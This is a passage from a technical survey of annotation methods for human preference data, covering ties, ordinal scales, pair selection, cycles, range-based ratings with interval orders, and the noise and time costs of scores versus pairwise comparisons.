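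Both models make ties most common between equally good items, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports the same pattern on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. In their basic form, however, both models use a single parameter for everyone, while real annotators differ widely. In a comparison of aesthetic quality described in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group's overall ranking. The researchers suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but annotators who saw the items differently from the group might also have found more pairs hard to judge.

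### What "about equal" can mean

An annotator may notice no difference, which is the case Rao and Kupper had in mind. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

Annotators can also notice a difference and still find the items equally good. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user wants to buy a suit. One reply asks about the price range and the other asks for measurements. An annotator might think that both are sensible places to start. But no person declared either example a tie. Liu and colleagues picked pairs whose average score difference across ten reward models was near zero, which can also happen when the models disagree.

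Sometimes an annotator, like Omar, lacks the context to compare two items. Another may understand both items but have no way to weigh their strengths against each other. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a method for decisions with several criteria that treats an option scoring 0, 0 and 2 as incomparable with one scoring 1, 1 and 0. The second option scores higher on two criteria, but it is so much worse on the third that the method does not rank it above the first.

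Being unable to compare two items differs from judging them equal. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) describes indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of information. One way to tell them apart is to make one item noticeably better and ask again. An annotator who had judged the items equal should now prefer the improved one. If the annotator still cannot choose, the items were probably incomparable.

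"About equal" is a convenient answer for someone who doesn't want to read carefully. Paying people according to their choices can discourage this. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), participants looked at menus of gift cards and could select as many options as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one menu at random. Participants who had selected everything on it received a random option, so anyone with a preference had a reason not to select everything. The 138 people in the analysis still selected both options on 16% of the two-option menus, which suggests that real indifference is common. They also took longer over these answers than over single choices (7.6 seconds against 5.8), although the second click may explain part of the difference. Gerasimou excluded three other participants who had selected everything on every menu, because their answers were uninformative.

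Annotators do not get to keep the comment they choose, so most projects cannot copy this payment scheme. They can offer more precise answers instead:

| Reason for the tie | Possible answer option | How to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No noticeable difference | "I see no difference in toxicity." | Count it as a tie. |
| Equal for different reasons | "They differ, but they are equally toxic overall." | Count it as a tie and record the reason. |
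| Unable to compare | "I can't tell which is more toxic." | Leave it out of the scores, and add context or clarify the criteria. |
| Lack of effort | None, because careless annotators would not pick it | Include some pairs with an obvious difference, and repeat others later. |

*Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* uses a simpler version, in which people can call two options equivalent or decline to give an opinion. An "equivalent" answer gives each option half a point, while a declined comparison is left blank. Many datasets don't make even this distinction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for reward models in which the middle answer can mean either that the responses are approximately equal or that the annotator is unsure which is better.

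Removing the tie option does not solve the problem, because raters then have to guess when two responses seem about equal. Liu and colleagues calculate that reward models trained on these guesses underestimate the differences between responses.

### Slightly, moderately and strongly better

Annotators can also answer that one item is slightly or much better than the other. A model can handle these answers with the same kind of score by adding cut-points to the scale of perceived differences. Rao and Kupper's model has two, at −τ and τ, which separate "less", "about equal" and "greater". Seven possible answers need six cut-points. If it makes no difference which item comes first, the cut-points below zero mirror those above it, so only three of the six have to be estimated.

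Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, applied this method to an older experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. For each pair, they could report a mild, moderate or strong preference for either ribbon, or no preference. Agresti's logistic model gave the best ribbon, number 3, a score of 0.887 and the worst, number 4, a score of −1.048. The difference of about 1.94 produces these predictions for the comparison between them:

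| Answer | Perceived difference | Secretaries who gave it | Number the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for 3 | Above 2.40 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Moderate preference for 3 | 0.83 to 2.40 | 13 | 11.0 |
| Mild preference for 3 | 0.37 to 0.83 | 1 | 2.3 |
| No preference | −0.37 to 0.37 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mild preference for 4 | −0.83 to −0.37 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Moderate preference for 4 | −2.40 to −0.83 | 1 | 1.4 |
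| Strong preference for 4 | Below −2.40 | 0 | 0.4 |

"Moderate" covers more than three times as much of the scale as "mild". Coding mild, moderate and strong as 1, 2 and 3 would hide this difference. The widths also depend on the labels and the people, so cut-points from one project may not suit another. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the cut-points from the data in the same way when they train reward models.

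Extra answer options also bring back differences in scale use, because two annotators can agree that a comment is worse but disagree about what "moderately worse" means.

### Reducing the number of pairs

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten items make 45 pairs, which one person could compare in an afternoon, but 100 items make 4,950. Projects with large sets therefore have to collect only some of the comparisons.

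The simplest remedy is to compare only a sample of the pairs. Ocampo and colleagues used a dataset of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, in which crowd workers had compared only arguments on the same topic. There would be almost 40,000 such pairs if the topics were all the same size, and more otherwise. The dataset covers 13,952 of them, so each argument appears in about 22 comparisons on average. Only one worker judged each pair, which kept the cost down but left no way to measure disagreement.

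The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Suppose a project can compare only 99 pairs from a set of 100 items, with the same number of answers for each pair. If it compared each item with the next in a chain, all the items would be connected, but the estimated difference between the first and last would combine the errors of 99 comparisons. If it compared every item with one central item instead, any two items would be at most two comparisons apart. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows mathematically that the accuracy of the scores depends on the structure of this network. A good network would not split in two if a few comparisons were removed.

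If the central item is much milder than most of the others, nearly every answer will be the same and will reveal little about how toxic the others are. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one answer gives about a score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. An evenly matched pair gives 0.25, about 25 times as much as a pair in which one item wins 99% of the time.

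For this reason, some projects choose pairs adaptively, using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. To place a new comment in a ranked list of 100, an annotator can compare it with one in the middle, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and continue until its place is found, which takes at most seven comparisons. Ranking 100 comments from scratch this way takes at most 573 comparisons instead of 4,950, provided that every answer is correct. One early mistake can send a comment to the wrong half of the list, so real projects need to repeat some comparisons. Adaptive selection also steers annotators towards the closest pairs, where they make the most mistakes and declare the most ties.

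Best-worst scaling gets several comparisons from one question. The annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the two extremes. Suppose Omar has to choose the most and least toxic of these comments:

- A: "Thanks, that helps."
- B: "Oh, that's just perfect."
- C: "You're being ridiculous."
- D: "Shut up, you idiot."

Omar picks D as the most toxic and A as the least. D is then more toxic than A, B and C, and B and C are more toxic than A. His two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only B and C, which he could not have decided anyway.

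A common way to score an item is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least toxic from the number of times they picked it as most toxic, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If a comment appeared in eight sets and people picked it as most toxic in five and least toxic in one, it would score (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. Showing 100 comments eight times each takes 200 sets of four, which yield 1,000 comparisons from 400 choices.

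These comparisons are less informative than 1,000 separate ones. If Omar misread D, he would get three of them wrong at once. He also has to read four items before answering, which is fine for short comments but tiring for long chatbot replies. The standard form has no tie option, so if B and C had been tied as the most toxic, he would have had to guess.

### Cycles

Sometimes the answers form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can fit all three results. But a cycle doesn't necessarily mean anyone has contradictory opinions.

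Some cycles occur by chance. If three comments are equally toxic and annotators have to pick one from each pair, random answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Chance cycles can occur even when the comments clearly differ. If A scores 1 point more than B and B scores 1 point more than C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a cycle in about 13% of cases when each pair gets a single answer.

One person can also produce a cycle by changing criteria from pair to pair, such as by judging one pair on swearing and another on threats. Gerasimou had to remove an average of 11 of each participant's 50 choices before the rest fitted a single ranking, even with ties allowed. Simulated participants who chose at random needed at least 25 removals, so the real ones were far from random. These figures also include inconsistencies between menus of different sizes, so they don't show how common cycles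 are.

A group's majority judgments can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose Ruth ranks three comments A, B, C from most to least toxic, Omar ranks them B, C, A, and Ines ranks them C, A, B. Ruth and Ines put A above B, Ruth and Omar put B above C, and Omar and Ines put C above A. These three two-to-one majorities form a cycle.

A one-dimensional score cannot represent this. Hamilton and colleagues show that once a project has fixed which pairs to compare and how often, the Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. In the example, each comment wins three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts an even split for every pair. The scores would be the same if every answer were reversed, or if everyone found the three comments equally toxic.

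A tie option can help distinguish the two situations, since people who find the comments equally toxic should often answer "about equal", while Ruth, Omar and Ines would not. Comparing the predicted and actual shares of answers for each pair would also reveal the cycle, if enough people had judged each pair to rule out chance.

Ties can look inconsistent too. An annotator might call A and B about equal, call B and C about equal, and still say that A is more toxic than C. A one-dimensional score can explain this. If A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the annotator notices only differences above 0.7, they will notice only the difference between A and C.

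## Deriving comparisons from ranges

Ruth and Ines both gave "Oh, that's just perfect." a range of 4 to 4, even though Ines thinks worse of it. Their ranges for a second comment show the difference. Ruth places "You're being ridiculous." at 5 and Ines places it at 3, so Ruth must find the first comment less toxic than the second, and Ines must find it more toxic. A developer can infer this without asking either of them a pairwise question, and still knows where each of them put both comments on the scale.

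### The overlap rule

If one annotator's ranges for two items do not overlap, the item with the higher range is greater. Item A is therefore greater than item B when L(A) > U(B), where L is a range's lower bound and U is its upper bound. If the ranges overlap, the items are about equal. Ranges that share only an endpoint count as overlapping. This rarely matters on a continuous slider, but on a seven-point scale many pairs will share only an endpoint, such as 2 to 4 and 4 to 6.

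The rule only ever compares ranges from the same person, so it doesn't matter that Ines is sparing with high numbers. Counting the results over all annotators gives the relation distribution, which is the shares of annotators for whom the first item is greater, less or about equal. Suppose three people place two items on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Annotator | Item A | Item B | Result from the ranges | Result from the midpoints |
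|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | B greater | B greater (0.30 and 0.60) |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 | About equal | B greater (0.45 and 0.65) |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 | A greater | A greater (0.70 and 0.40) |

Comparing the ranges produces one vote for each answer. Comparing the midpoints, which stand in for the point ratings these people might have given, produces two votes for B and one for A.

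The Wasserstein distance between two such results is the smallest total movement of votes that turns one distribution into the other. "About equal" is one step from both "A greater" and "B greater". Here a third of the votes has to move one step, from "B greater" to "about equal", so the distance is 1/3. Moving that third to "A greater" would take two steps and give 2/3. Reversing an answer therefore counts as a worse mistake than missing a tie.

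The rule does not account for how much two ranges overlap. Annotator 2's ranges overlap only from 0.5 to 0.6. If all positions within a range were equally likely and the two positions were independent, B would be higher about 94% of the time. The rule still records a tie, but it would record a vote for B if the annotator had ended A's range at 0.49.

Unlike a tie that an annotator declares directly, a tie derived from ranges lets the developer infer why the items tied. Two ranges of 4 to 5 suggest that the items are close. A range of 2 to 6 against one of 4 to 4 suggests that the annotator couldn't settle on a rating for the first item.

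### Testing the rule against direct comparisons

The third Goldilocks study tested how well ranges recover the answers that people give when they compare items directly. Chen and colleagues divided 100 comments and 80 food photographs into sequences of ten. Five annotators gave ranges for each sequence. Other workers compared all 45 pairs in each sequence and could call the items in a pair indistinguishable. The researchers treated these workers' relation distributions as the truth and tried to reproduce them in three ways:

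- **Ranges.** They applied the overlap rule to each annotator's ranges and counted the results.
- **Point ratings compared directly.** They compared each annotator's point ratings, so the item with the higher rating won however small the difference was.
- **Confidence intervals.** They averaged everyone's point ratings for each item, calculated a 95% confidence interval around the average, and applied the overlap rule to these intervals. This gives a single answer for the whole group, so all the votes go to it.

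For the three annotators above, confidence intervals based on the midpoints would run from about 0.25 to 0.71 for A and from 0.40 to 0.70 for B. These intervals overlap, so all three votes would go to "about equal", even though two of the annotators see a clear difference.

The average distances from the direct comparisons were as follows, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

| Task | Ranges | Point ratings compared directly | Confidence intervals |
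|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.451 |
| How filling the food looks | 0.424 | 0.449 | 0.597 |

Ranges came closest in both tasks, but they beat plain point ratings by only 9% for toxicity and 6% for food. If the answers are one step apart, as in the example, the gain for toxicity equals moving one annotator in five by one step on about one pair in six. Chen and colleagues report no significance test for these distances, although they tested several other results, so the difference could be due to chance.

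It could also be due to the anchors. People who gave point ratings saw only text labels, while people who gave ranges also saw example items and their own earlier placements. In the first study, examples alone reduced disagreement by 13% in both of these tasks. Comparing the ranges with their midpoints would have shown what the ranges added, because both would have come from the same people using the same anchors.

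Point ratings were at another disadvantage because two placements on a slider almost never match exactly. Comparing them directly therefore produces hardly any ties, while the workers who compared the items could declare as many as they liked. A developer could easily fix this by counting ratings within, say, 0.05 of each other as about equal. Chen and colleagues did not try such a threshold, though one might close the gap.

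The lead over confidence intervals is larger, at 26% and 29%, but confidence intervals are a weak baseline. They measure the precision of the average rating, not the ambiguity of the item. With four times as many raters, they would be about half as wide, and many of the ties would disappear. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is also a strict test, because when two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the difference between the averages is significant at about p = 0.006.

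This strictness helps explain another of the study's results. Of the relations that people could distinguish in direct comparisons, confidence intervals wrongly turned 43.5% into ties for toxicity and 68.1% for food, while ranges did so for 22.1% and 30.9%. These figures count only false ties, so a method that never declared a tie would score 0%. Chen and colleagues don't report the opposite mistake of separating items that people had found indistinguishable.

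Even a perfect method would not have reached a distance of zero, because different people gave the ranges and the comparisons. Suppose 70% of a large population would call an item greater, 20% about equal and 10% less. Two random groups of five from this population would differ by 0.35 on average, again with adjacent answers one step apart. Much of the distance in the table may therefore be sampling variation that affects all three methods. If so, the percentages above understate how much the methods differ in the part of the distance that depends on the method. A study in which the same people gave both ranges and comparisons would remove this problem. It would also test whether a person's ranges predict that person's own comparisons, which this study could not do.

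### Interval orders and semiorders

Like the ties that annotators declare, ties derived from ranges are not transitive, so two items that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. For example, a range of 0.1 to 0.3 overlaps with one of 0.2 to 0.5, which overlaps with one of 0.4 to 0.6, but the first lies entirely below the last.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory of preference that allows for this. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's example of 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, each of the others contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five cubes. Someone who prefers the first cup to the last still cannot taste the difference between neighboring cups, so each neighboring pair is tied. If a developer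 put every tied pair in the same group, all 401 cups would end up together, including the first and last. Grouping comments into levels of toxicity by their ties would fail for the same reason.

If A's range lies above B's and B's lies above C's, then A's lies above C's. Comparisons derived from one person's ranges therefore can't form a cycle, although the majority results for a group can.

Comparisons derived from an annotator's ranges, which can vary in width, form an interval order, a structure Peter Fishburn described in 1970. If the ranges all have the same width, the comparisons form a semiorder, the special case of an interval order used in Luce's theory. Each structure rules out certain patterns of answers, so an annotator's direct comparisons can show whether any set of ranges could have produced them.

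If an annotator says that A is greater than B and that C is greater than D, then in an interval order, A must be greater than D or C must be greater than B. If A is not greater than D, the top of D's range is at least as high as the bottom of A's. B's range lies below the bottom of A's, and C's lies above the top of D's, so C is greater than B. Conversely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, Fishburn showed that if a person's answers always meet this condition, some set of ranges will reproduce them.

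An annotator could violate the condition by judging threat A worse than threat B and insult C worse than insult D, while being unable to rank any threat against any insult. No ranges on a single scale can produce those answers. A cycle of comparisons also violates the condition.

A semiorder must also meet a second condition, which *Tolerances, interval orders, and semiorders* (Janowitz, 1994) states alongside the first. If A is greater than B and B is greater than C, any other item D must be less than A or greater than C. B's range lies between A's and C's without touching either. When all ranges have the same width, D's range is no wider than B's, so it cannot touch both A's and C's.

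Omar's ranges break this second condition, and so don't form a semiorder, because of one ambiguous comment. Suppose he is sure that three other comments belong at 2.5, 4 and 5.5. He can order those three, but his range of 2 to 6 for "Oh, that's just perfect." overlaps with all of them.

Only direct comparisons can test these conditions, because comparisons derived from ranges always meet the first, and meet the second whenever the ranges are equally wide. The annotator would also have to answer each question several times, since a single careless click can make the answers violate either condition.

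The fixed width of a semiorder corresponds to the tie threshold τ in the Rao-Kupper model. Without the random error, an annotator in that model answers "greater" whenever the score difference is above τ. Giving every item a range of width τ, centered on its score, and applying the overlap rule would produce the same answers. Suzuki cites a 1958 theorem by Scott and Suppes that scores with a single threshold can represent any semiorder on a finite set of items. Adding the random error turns the annotator's definite answers into probabilities. Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* makes this connection more general, with a single model that covers both Luce's theory of thresholds and his later theory of choice probabilities.

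If the ranges have different widths w, two of them stay apart only when the distance between their centers is greater than

(w(A) + w(B)) / 2

The threshold is then the average of the two widths, so it differs from pair to pair. The ordinary Rao-Kupper model uses one τ for every pair, so it would treat Omar's doubtful comment like any other. A project with ranges could calculate a separate threshold for each pair, but it would first have to convert the widths to the same units as the scores.

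### Uncertainty shared between two items

A teaching assistant has to grade two essays and isn't sure how strict to be. By a strict standard, she would give the first essay 61 and the second 59. By a lenient one, she would give them 81 and 79. If she rounds these scores to the nearest ten, both essays get a range of 60 to 80, so they count as about equal under the overlap rule. But she is certain the first essay is better, because it scores two points higher by either standard.

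A grader may be unsure which standard to use, but she will apply the same one to both essays, so their grades will rise or fall together. Separate ranges cannot show this link because each covers only one essay. When she compares the essays directly, her doubt about the standard does not affect which one she ranks higher.

This kind of uncertainty can greatly increase the number of false ties. Suppose the choice of standard could shift all grades together by up to 10 points in either direction, and the assistant's doubts about a particular essay could move its grade by another 2. Her ranges would be 24 points wide, so the rule would separate two essays only if their centers were more than 24 points apart, even though she would be certain of the order whenever they were more than 4 points apart.

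Philosophers have faced the same problem when comparing the value of things. Joshua Gert assigned each item a range of strengths with which a rational person might prefer it. He used the overlap rule, calling one item better than another only if the bottom of its range was above the top of the other's. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) criticizes this proposal for assuming that any strength from one range can go with any strength from the other. In the teaching assistant's case, this would mean she might grade one essay strictly and the other leniently.

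Rabinowicz instead considers every complete ranking that a rational person might hold, and calls one item better than another if it ranks higher in all of them. The assistant has two such rankings, one strict and one lenient, and the first essay ranks higher in both.

Decision theorists make a similar distinction when they choose between options without knowing the exact probabilities. Under a rule called interval dominance, they reject an option only if its highest possible expected value is below the lowest possible expected value of some other option. Under a rule called maximality, they reject an option if some other option has a higher expected value for every set of probabilities they consider possible, which can happen even when the ranges overlap. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that interval dominance never rejects an option that maximality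 would keep and is quicker to calculate, so it can serve as a first step. An annotation project could similarly use ranges to settle the pairs whose ranges don't overlap, then ask annotators to compare the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also describes a more flexible structure, in which each item has a score and each pair has its own threshold. It could represent the teaching assistant's answers, with a low threshold for two essays on the same question and a higher one for essays on different questions. For a finite set of items, it rules out only answers that form a cycle. Its thresholds can take any positive value, but under the overlap rule a pair's threshold is always the average of the two ranges' widths. Someone who has only the ranges can't tell that the assistant's threshold for her two essays is much lower than that average.

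Goldilocks partly avoids the problem because its anchors show annotators how strict the scale is. But if they are still unsure how strict to be, they must choose which information to record. Suppose the assistant has placed the weaker essay at 60 to 80 and now has to set the lower bound for the better one. The interface shows the weaker essay at its upper bound, 80. She is certain that the new essay is better, so the instructions require her to move the handle past 80, although by the strict standard she would give it only 61. If she stops at 61, her range includes that grade, but it overlaps the weaker essay's range and no longer records her certainty about the order.

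The rule is less justified outside Goldilocks, because annotators may draw their ranges without comparing items. If Ruth would accept any rating from 3 to 5 for one comment and from 4 to 6 for another, the ranges overlap, so she would accept ratings that put either comment higher. She might still have a firm view about which is worse. Rabinowicz explains that two items are strictly equal under Gert's rule only if both have the same single-point range, which is rare.

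With confidence intervals, the rule is too cautious even when the uncertainty about each item is independent. If an annotator gives two 90% intervals of equal width that just touch, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the annotator should be about 99% sure which item is higher. If the intervals overlap even slightly, the rule declares a tie. Overconfident annotators draw narrower intervals, which would offset some of this caution, but a project shouldn't rely on their overconfidence to correct the rule.

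### What comparisons cannot recover

A developer can convert ranges into comparisons but not the reverse, because comparisons don't record the items' positions on the scale. Annotator 1 placed item B at 0.5 to 0.7, but would still answer "B greater" if it were at 0.9 to 1.0. A website that hides every comment above 0.8 would hide B only at the higher range.

Chen and colleagues note that comparisons also reveal an item's ambiguity only indirectly, through how many other items an annotator cannot distinguish from it. A comment with many ties might be ambiguous, or it might be clear but deserve nearly the same rating as many other comments.

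A project can recover positions by including some items whose positions are already known. If an annotator finds a new comment more toxic than one at 0.6 and less toxic than one at 0.7, the new comment belongs between 0.6 and 0.7. Goldilocks annotators make the same kind of comparison each time they move a handle past an anchor.

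## Noise, time and cost of the three kinds of question

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that the argument for always asking for scores fails if people answer scoring and comparison questions in different ways. The argument is that a developer can sort scores into an order, so scores contain everything that comparisons would have provided and more.

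### Why comparisons are not just sorted scores

The argument relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on data can add information about whatever produced the data. Sorting is a calculation, so an order obtained by sorting scores cannot be more informative than the scores.

This is true, but it applies to comparisons only if people score each item in their heads and check which score is higher. In one of Shah and colleagues' tasks, people had to say whether San Francisco is farther from Austin than Charlotte is from Boston. They could answer by picturing a map, without any idea of the mileage. If they had to type two mileages instead, they would have to convert each pictured distance into miles, which adds error to both numbers, and sorting the numbers afterward doesn't remove that error.

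The same thing can happen with toxic comments. If Ruth grows more lenient during an afternoon, she may give the worse of two comments a lower toxicity rating because she rated it an hour later. She would be less likely to make this mistake if she saw both comments together.

### Seven experiments

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to type a number for every item or to see the same items in pairs and pick the larger one, with no option to call a tie. To compare the methods, they used the typed numbers to order consecutive items and counted how often the order was wrong, treating a tie as half an error. Advertising taglines and the relevance of search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means the share of answers that conflicted with each other.

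The 2014 paper's most striking result concerned distances between cities. Direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and sorted scores 46% of the time. The median worker took 84 seconds to make the comparisons and 305 seconds to give the scores. But Shah and colleagues revised several figures in their 2015 paper, and the 2016 journal version by Shah et al. has the same revised figures:

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, sorted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
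|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

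The gap for distances shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. For taglines, comparisons did slightly better in the first version, with 29% against 31%, but scores do slightly better in the revised one. By a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations, only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly too large to be due to chance. Both are perceptual tasks, where people can see or hear a difference without having a unit for it. Of the seven tasks, judging taglines is the closest to judging chatbot replies, and the tagline results give no reason to think that comparisons are less noisy than scores.

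Comparisons took 27% to 56% less time, but these times are for a whole task, and the two versions may not have required the same number of answers. If the ten photographs in the age task appeared as five pairs, workers spent about 6 seconds on each comparison and 7 seconds on each age, so most of the apparent saving came from answering fewer questions.

### Noise in the combined scores

Even an accurate comparison provides little information, because it has only two possible answers, while a score out of 100 can distinguish many more levels. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether comparisons or scores give better estimates of the items' values once a project combines many people's answers.

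Suppose a project collects n answers about d items. If it asks for scores, each item gets n/d of them, and each score equals the item's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ_c. If it asks for comparisons, annotators judge every pair equally often. As in Thurstone's model, each annotator perceives the true difference between two items plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The researchers measured the average squared error per item in the worst case, assuming the best possible method of estimation. For scores, this error is

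σ_c² × d/n

For comparisons, they proved that with enough answers it lies between

0.0008κ × σ² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ)], where B is the most that any item's value can differ from the average. Two items can differ by at most 2B, and κ is the probability of one answer times the probability of the other when they differ by that much. It cannot exceed 0.25.

All three expressions contain d/n, so doubling the number of answers halves the squared error with either method. If comparisons are better with 1,000 answers, they should still be better with 10,000. The choice depends on how noisy each answer is and how far apart the items are, not on the size of the project.

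The bounds are too far apart to settle the choice in practice. Even when κ is close to 0.25, the upper bound is about 400,000 times the lower one. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if scores are about nine times as noisy, and for scores only if comparisons are about 70 times as noisy. Most real projects probably fall in between. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary for future work.

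A standard large-sample approximation is more useful when items are close together. The squared error for comparisons is then about

(π/4) × σ² × d/n

Comparisons therefore give better estimates than the same number of scores if σ is below about 1.13σ_c. The difference between two independent scores has a noise of 1.41σ_c, so a direct comparison has to be about 20% less noisy than that to reach the threshold. If people compared items by silently scoring both, comparisons would need 57% more answers to match the accuracy of scores. For items that are far apart, comparisons have to be even less noisy, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. A lower error rate in the table above therefore doesn't by itself make comparisons the better choice.

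Shah and colleagues also tested the combined estimates on three tasks. They picked five workers at random from each group, estimated the items' values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. The average squared errors were as follows:

| Task | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 |

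Only the gap for distances is clearly larger than the margins of error, and there is reason to doubt it. The researchers also reported a rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If 20% of pairs are in the wrong order, the correlation should be about 0.6. For distance scores it was 0.085, which fits the 46% error rate in the first version of the paper much better than the revised 20%. In the other five cases, the correlation is within 0.12 of what the revised error rates would suggest. The combined estimates are the same in both versions, so the estimate for distance scores may still reflect the figures the researchers later changed. A few wildly wrong mileages could also have distorted the averages.

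The test also left out an important advantage of scores. Shah and colleagues rescaled the estimates to the known range of the true values, which gave the comparisons a scale that comparisons alone cannot provide. But the comparisons did order the items better than the scores, with rank correlations of 0.513 against 0.304 for piano notes and 0.277 against 0.129 for spelling.

### The time needed for ranges

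None of these experiments included ranges. For those, the best timings come from the Goldilocks studies, in which Chen and colleagues recorded how long workers took to judge ten items, including training. The median times in seconds were:

| Task | Point ratings | Ranges | All 45 comparisons | Point ratings plus comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How filling the food looks | 307.5 | 429.5 | 513.5 | 821 |
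| Toxicity | 238 | 592.5 | 502 | 740 |

Chen and colleagues write that Goldilocks can be 20% to 48% more efficient. That is the saving over collecting both point ratings and comparisons, as in the last column. Ranges took 16% less time than comparisons alone for food but 18% more for toxicity. They took 40% more time than point ratings alone for food and about two and a half times as long for toxicity.

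Collecting both point ratings and pairwise comparisons is a reasonable baseline for a project that needs positions on the scale as well as ties. The project wouldn't have to compare all 45 pairs, because it could estimate the missing comparisons with a statistical model. For toxicity, 20 well-chosen pairs would take about 223 seconds at the same speed. Adding the point ratings brings the total to 461 seconds, less than ranges take.

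At the speeds for the toxicity task, one person would need about 40 minutes to give point ratings for 100 comments and 99 minutes to give ranges. Comparing all 4,950 pairs would take more than 15 hours, but comparing a sample of 500 pairs would take about 93 minutes. These estimates are probably too high for long sessions, because they include the training time again for every ten items.

Ranges take longer to give than point ratings and were only slightly more accurate, coming 9% closer to the direct comparisons of toxicity. In the time five people need to give ranges, about 12 could give point ratings, and the larger group would provide a more stable estimate of how opinions are distributed. Chen and colleagues did not compare the methods with equal working time, so it isn't clear that ranges would still have been more accurate.

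They suggest that better consistency could reduce the number of annotators a project needs. Example anchors reduced the standard error by 13%, so a project could reach the same precision with about 24% fewer annotators. That would roughly offset the extra time in the food task but not in the toxicity task. A project could also get the same benefit without ranges by showing the examples next to an ordinary rating scale.

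### When reading takes most of the time

These studies used photographs, short comments and other items that people can take in quickly. Chatbot replies can take much longer to read, which changes the relative time the questions take. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators read a difficult query and two long responses. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds. Doing this and also marking the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% more. The researchers think the difference was small because annotators already had to read carefully and work out the reasons for their choice.

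By the same reasoning, adding an "about equal" option or a second bound should take little extra time once someone has read a long reply. Goldilocks would still be slow for long replies, because its annotators compare each new item with several others and would have to read those too. A range without example anchors would avoid the extra reading, but annotators might use the scale differently from one another.

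The number of times people read each reply also matters. Five replies to a prompt need five ratings, but they make ten pairs, and each reply appears in four of them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judge five replies to each of about 5,000 prompts, and paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. Each comparison cost about twice as much as a rating, partly because they asked for it twice, with the replies in opposite orders. People can avoid some of the repeated reading if they see all five replies together.

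### Scoring similar items together

*Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) presents EASL, a method that combines ratings with comparisons. Annotators score five items on one screen, so they can compare the scores as they work. The software starts with the items whose scores are least certain and groups each with four others, favoring those with similar scores so far.

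For every item, the software keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. When an annotator gives a score s on a scale from 0 to 1, the software adds s to α and 1 − s to β. Its estimate of the item's value is

(α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

After scores of 0.8 and 0.6, α is 2.4 and β is 1.6, so the estimate is 0.7, the average of the two scores. Any advantage over ordinary ratings must therefore come from showing similar items together or from choosing which items to score again.

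The software measures its uncertainty with the variance

αβ / [(α + β)² × (α + β + 1)]

The variance EASL computes for an item falls as the item receives more scores, but it doesn't reflect whether annotators agree. Two scores of 0.7 produce the same α and β as one score of 0.4 and one of 1. EASL therefore doesn't send an item to more annotators just because the first ones disagreed.

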